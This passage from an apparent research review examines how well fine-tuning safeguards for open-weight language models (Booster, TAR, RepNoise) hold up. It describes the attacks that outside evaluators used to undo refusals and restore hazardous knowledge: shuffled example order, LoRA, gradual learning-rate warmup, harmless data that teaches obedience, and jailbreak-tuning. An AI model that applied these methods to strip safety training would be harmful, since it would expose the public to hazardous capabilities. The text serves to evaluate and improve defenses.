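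The harmful loss can therefore look nearly flat to a defender who simulates the attack in LoRA, yet be steep in the directions that the filters remove. A full-parameter attacker can use those directions from the first step. A LoRA attacker may also work in a different space from the defender's, since a new adapter starts from a new random $A$. The 9% figure is probably too low for Booster, because about 10,000 updates of safety training can move $A$ and $B$ toward directions that affect harmful answers. But one LoRA step changes $W$ by a matrix of rank at most 64, while the full gradient can have a rank of up to 4,096. Booster did poorly against full-parameter fine-tuning in Patcher's tests, but too many other things differed in those tests to show that the update method was the cause.

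Simulating full-parameter attacks covers LoRA attacks better than the reverse, at least at first. If the full gradient $G$ is tiny, then $GA^\top$ is also tiny for any $A$ of ordinary size, so a model that is flat in all its weights is also flat for a new adapter. This holds only near the released weights. A LoRA attack then follows its own path and may never reach the points the defender prepared the model for.

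### TAR's results against 26 attacks

TAR shows both how far a simulation can generalize and where it stops. Tamirisa and colleagues trained its biology safeguard against six simulated attacks, which differed in their data and learning rate. All six updated every weight for 64 steps with the same optimizer. The real attacks ran for 500 steps and varied the optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, dataset and update method. There were 26 of them for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, and each ran with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%:

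| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best other safeguard after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

These attacks were nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, and some used a biology dataset that TAR had never trained against. The Booster and Vaccine papers tested a much narrower range of settings.

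TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some unfamiliar learning rates. Only one tested learning rate fell outside the training range, and it was a tenth of the lowest rate in that range, so an attack with a lower learning rate seems to have succeeded where attacks with higher ones failed.

The averages in the table partly hide this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that only two of the biology attacks used LoRA, although LoRA was the most effective method. If both had restored the original 70.5% and the other 24 had achieved nothing, the average would have been only 31.4%, which looks like a successful defense. An attacker would use LoRA, so the worst result matters more than the average.

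Tamirisa and colleagues also showed that a defender can repair a known weakness. One kind of attack trains on hazardous and ordinary biology text in separate stages. When TAR's training didn't include this kind of attack, two 500-step versions raised accuracy to 58.7% on average. After the researchers added a 64-step version to the training, the same two attacks reached only 29.7%. The original simulated attacks were long enough but of the wrong kind. The researchers expect that similar patches could easily fix the remaining weaknesses. This seems plausible for weaknesses the defender knows about, but an attacker can look for new ones after the model's release.

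### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise because the designers of both had stated clearly what their defenses should withstand. Their tests stayed within those limits and used the models the designers had released.

They first reran the original attacks with the training examples in random order, using five random seeds for each attack. For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps. In the original results, two of these had failed completely and one had raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. For each of the three attacks, the best of the five new runs raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the model's accuracy before it had any safeguard.

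RepNoise had the same problem. The original paper reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the three original learning rates, the most harmful of the five new runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise. The original code kept the examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable word, so repeating the original test could not have revealed this variation.

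Taking the best of five runs favors the attacker, but a real attacker would do the same. For example, if an attack broke a defense in three runs out of ten, someone who ran it five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced part of it to a fault in a software library, which had replaced their random seeds with a default. As a result, the attacks in their original tests used only example orders already used in the simulated attacks. When the order was new, TAR's protection held reliably for only about 500 steps, so the model had apparently overfit to particular sequences of examples as well as to particular data. A defender who simulates only one step has no sequence to overfit to, but the step still depends on which examples are in the batch.

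### Software and learning-rate schedules

The program used to run the attack also affected the results. The original RepNoise evaluation used a custom program that trained the model on the questions and the blank filler that pads short examples, as well as on the answers. Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program and trained only on the answers. The attack became more consistent, and the RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

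They also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. When they repeated the attack with separate sets of questions, the models with and without RepNoise again did not differ significantly.

For TAR, the most revealing change was to the learning-rate schedule. To find out why some attacks failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradient at each step. In the failed attacks, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss shot up. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and wrecked the model. When they raised the learning rate more slowly at the start and lowered it later, the spike mostly disappeared. The attack then recovered much of the hazardous knowledge every time, in the same 1,000 steps and with nearly the same amount of computation.

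TAR simulates 64 steps, but much of its protection seems to have come from the first few, so simulating more steps doesn't guarantee protection throughout an attack. TAR's entropy loss stayed high at every simulated step, but the simulated attacks all started at the full learning rate. An attacker who uses a lower learning rate for the early steps may reach weights that the simulated attacks never reached.

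The same mechanism might explain TAR's weakness to LoRA. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first LoRA updates change the product $BA$ very little, which resembles a slow start. One could easily check this by recording the gradients during a LoRA attack on TAR.

### When the test prompt hides the knowledge

Some of Qi and colleagues' changes were to how they questioned the model. The first public version of TAR's biology model scored about 25% on the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues then asked the same questions in chat format and let the model answer in its own words. Human readers and a language model separately identified which answer the TAR model had chosen. The TAR model scored above 45% by either count, without any fine-tuning.

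Tamirisa and colleagues found that the text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which stayed near 25% in both formats.

The second version had a different problem, a loss of general ability. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions about basic biology and measured the perplexity of its replies, which is higher when another language model, GPT-2, assigns the text a lower probability, as it does with garbled text. Perplexity was 16.4 for the second version, 5.0 for the first and 3.8 for the original model. The second version answered 4.8% of grade-school math problems correctly, against 74.4% for the original. It also complied with 18.8% of the general harmful requests in HEx-PHI, against 4.3% for the original.

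### Are these corner cases?

Huang and colleagues respond to these findings in the Booster paper by accepting that TAR and RepNoise fail in "some corner attack cases". They argue that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue, even if these defenses face attacks that are hard to predict.

"Corner case" is a poor description of these attacks when the weights can be downloaded. Shuffling the data is standard practice in training, LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, and a gradual start is an ordinary precaution against unstable training. An attacker could use all three without knowing that the model had a defense.

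The description fits a fine-tuning service better, because a customer controls only the data and can't make most of these changes. But a customer may be able to resubmit the same data and get a different random order each time.

Qi and colleagues didn't test Booster. They acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they would count protection against accidental damage as progress, but they want narrower claims about what defenses can do. They compare the problem to burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a language model would specify the permitted update methods, settings and data as well as the number of steps.

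### Harmless data that weakens refusals

The one-step defenses in templates 1 and 3 prepare for an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals. They built a stronger attack from harmless questions whose answers taught the model to adopt an obedient persona. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson showed how to find the most damaging examples in an ordinary instruction dataset by selecting those that the model represents internally in a similar way to harmful ones.

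In the later study, Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with both kinds of data. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples for at most 50 steps largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Since the examples contained no harmful answers, Qi and colleagues argue that RepNoise had hidden the harmful information instead of removing it.

Booster's results seem to conflict with this. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless sentiment examples, the harmful score was 1.3 for the undefended model, 1.3 for Vaccine and 1.9 for Booster. In the Vaccine paper, the Vaccine model's score also hardly changed after clean fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison of harmful and sentiment data and concluded that updates on harmful data are the root cause of broken safety training.

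These results are compatible, because harmless datasets differ a lot. In the sentiment task, the instruction never changes and the right answer is a single word, so the model learns very little about how to respond to open-ended requests. The 100 examples used against RepNoise came from sets that researchers had written or selected for their effect on safety. One simple labeling task is weak evidence for a general claim about root causes. The obvious next step would be to test Booster on clean, open-ended instructions.

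It isn't settled which harmless examples are dangerous to fine-tune on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that ranking them by gradient did not identify the most dangerous ones. Selecting by internal representation may work better than by gradient, or the models and datasets may differ too much to compare the results.

Results for TAR also conflict. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned its biology model on economics texts, which raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% but accuracy on hazardous biology only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues used biology texts from outside the forbidden area and recovered much of the hazardous knowledge. Their texts were closer to the forbidden subject, and their learning rate was ten times as high. Either difference could explain the gap, so the economics result is reassuring mainly for customers whose tasks are far from the forbidden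 subject and whose settings are mild.

#### Why the harmful gradient may point elsewhere

Let $b$ be the loss on a customer's harmless data. A small step down $b$ changes the harmful loss $h$ and the alignment loss $f$ by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, \nabla h^\top \nabla b \qquad\qquad \Delta f \approx -\eta\, \nabla f^\top \nabla b$$

The first change is at most $\eta\|\nabla h\|\|\nabla b\|$. Booster makes $\|\nabla h\|$ small, so near the released weights it should keep harmless data from lowering the harmful loss quickly. Flattening the loss has this benefit for a step in any direction.

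The second change has no such limit. Booster lowers $f$ at the released weights but doesn't control how $f$ changes along $\nabla b$. Examples that teach obedience make the model more likely to open any reply with agreement, and many refusals depend on the first few words. Once a reply opens this way, the model can often continue with material it learned long before safety training. An attack of this sort could undo refusals by moving the weights in a direction quite unlike the gradient of harmful answers.

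Booster's simulated step reflects curvature only along the harmful gradient, so the harmful loss could be flat at release and still fall steeply later as the model is fine-tuned on harmless data. Simulating more steps on harmful data wouldn't necessarily help, because those steps would follow a different path from fine-tuning on harmless data.

An attacker with different harmful data can benefit similarly, because the gradient of the average loss on the defender's examples can be small even when other harmful answers have large gradients.

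A defender could add examples that are harmless in content but risky to train on to the simulated attack, much as Tamirisa and colleagues added the two-stage attack to TAR. But customers have legitimate reasons to train on almost any harmless data, and a defense that resists such training too strongly would make the model hard to adapt.

### A common test for 21 models

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, five of which had published defenses. For each model and attack pair, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the most harmful answers among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

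Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so neither has a clear advantage across models. The choice probably matters more when a defense is designed to resist only one of them. The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a harmful request comes with a manipulative prompt. It averaged 0.84 and did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models.

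Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, with little loss of capability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 with harmless data and 0.85 with malicious attacks. Because the search looks for the most harmful configuration, the 0.35 reflects a deliberate attempt to break the model with innocent-looking data. An ordinary customer who trains once would probably do less damage.

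Of the five published defenses, TAR reduced the worst result the most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model trained with TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless text differently, brought the average with harmless data down to 0.26 but left the average under malicious attacks at 0.85.

#### Booster under weak and strong attacks

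Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses, including Booster, to three models with eight billion weights each. With the default settings from the original papers, Booster's average under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

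Several of these defenses were meant to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues added a milder LoRA attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps, and tuned the defenses against it. Under this attack, tuning reduced Booster's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B. Under the strong LoRA attack, every version of Booster, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

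These results fit the view that one-step defenses help against small attacks and fail against large ones. They don't isolate the effect of attack length, because the two attacks also differ in their share of harmful data, and the search could choose different settings for each. If it chose a higher learning rate for the strong attack, that alone might explain much of the difference, since Booster seems to have performed badly when the learning rate was doubled.

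Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller search on two larger models. LoRA with 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Larger models don't appear to be safer from these attacks, though neither model had a special defense.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Hossain and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. They take these figures from a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

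TAR's history closely matches the statement. According to Qi and colleagues, its designers originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. The current version of the paper, revised after the outside tests and the correction of the software fault, reports consistent protection for 500 steps.

Qi and colleagues lowered the estimates without running longer attacks, by changing the order of the examples, the software, the schedule or the data. They broke TAR in 1,000 steps, well within the original claim. Their RepNoise runs were no longer than its largest original test, which used 10,000 examples in batches of four, or 2,500 steps. A figure such as "several hundred steps" therefore depends on the range of attacks tested, and a wider search could lower it again. That figure is already too high for RepNoise, since 100 harmless examples were enough to break it within 50 steps.

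The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are an exception to the pattern so far, but the models' own developers ran the 10,000-step test. The 72 long attacks by Zloczower and colleagues are closer to what Casper and colleagues describe, because outsiders ran them on defenses that protect refusals.
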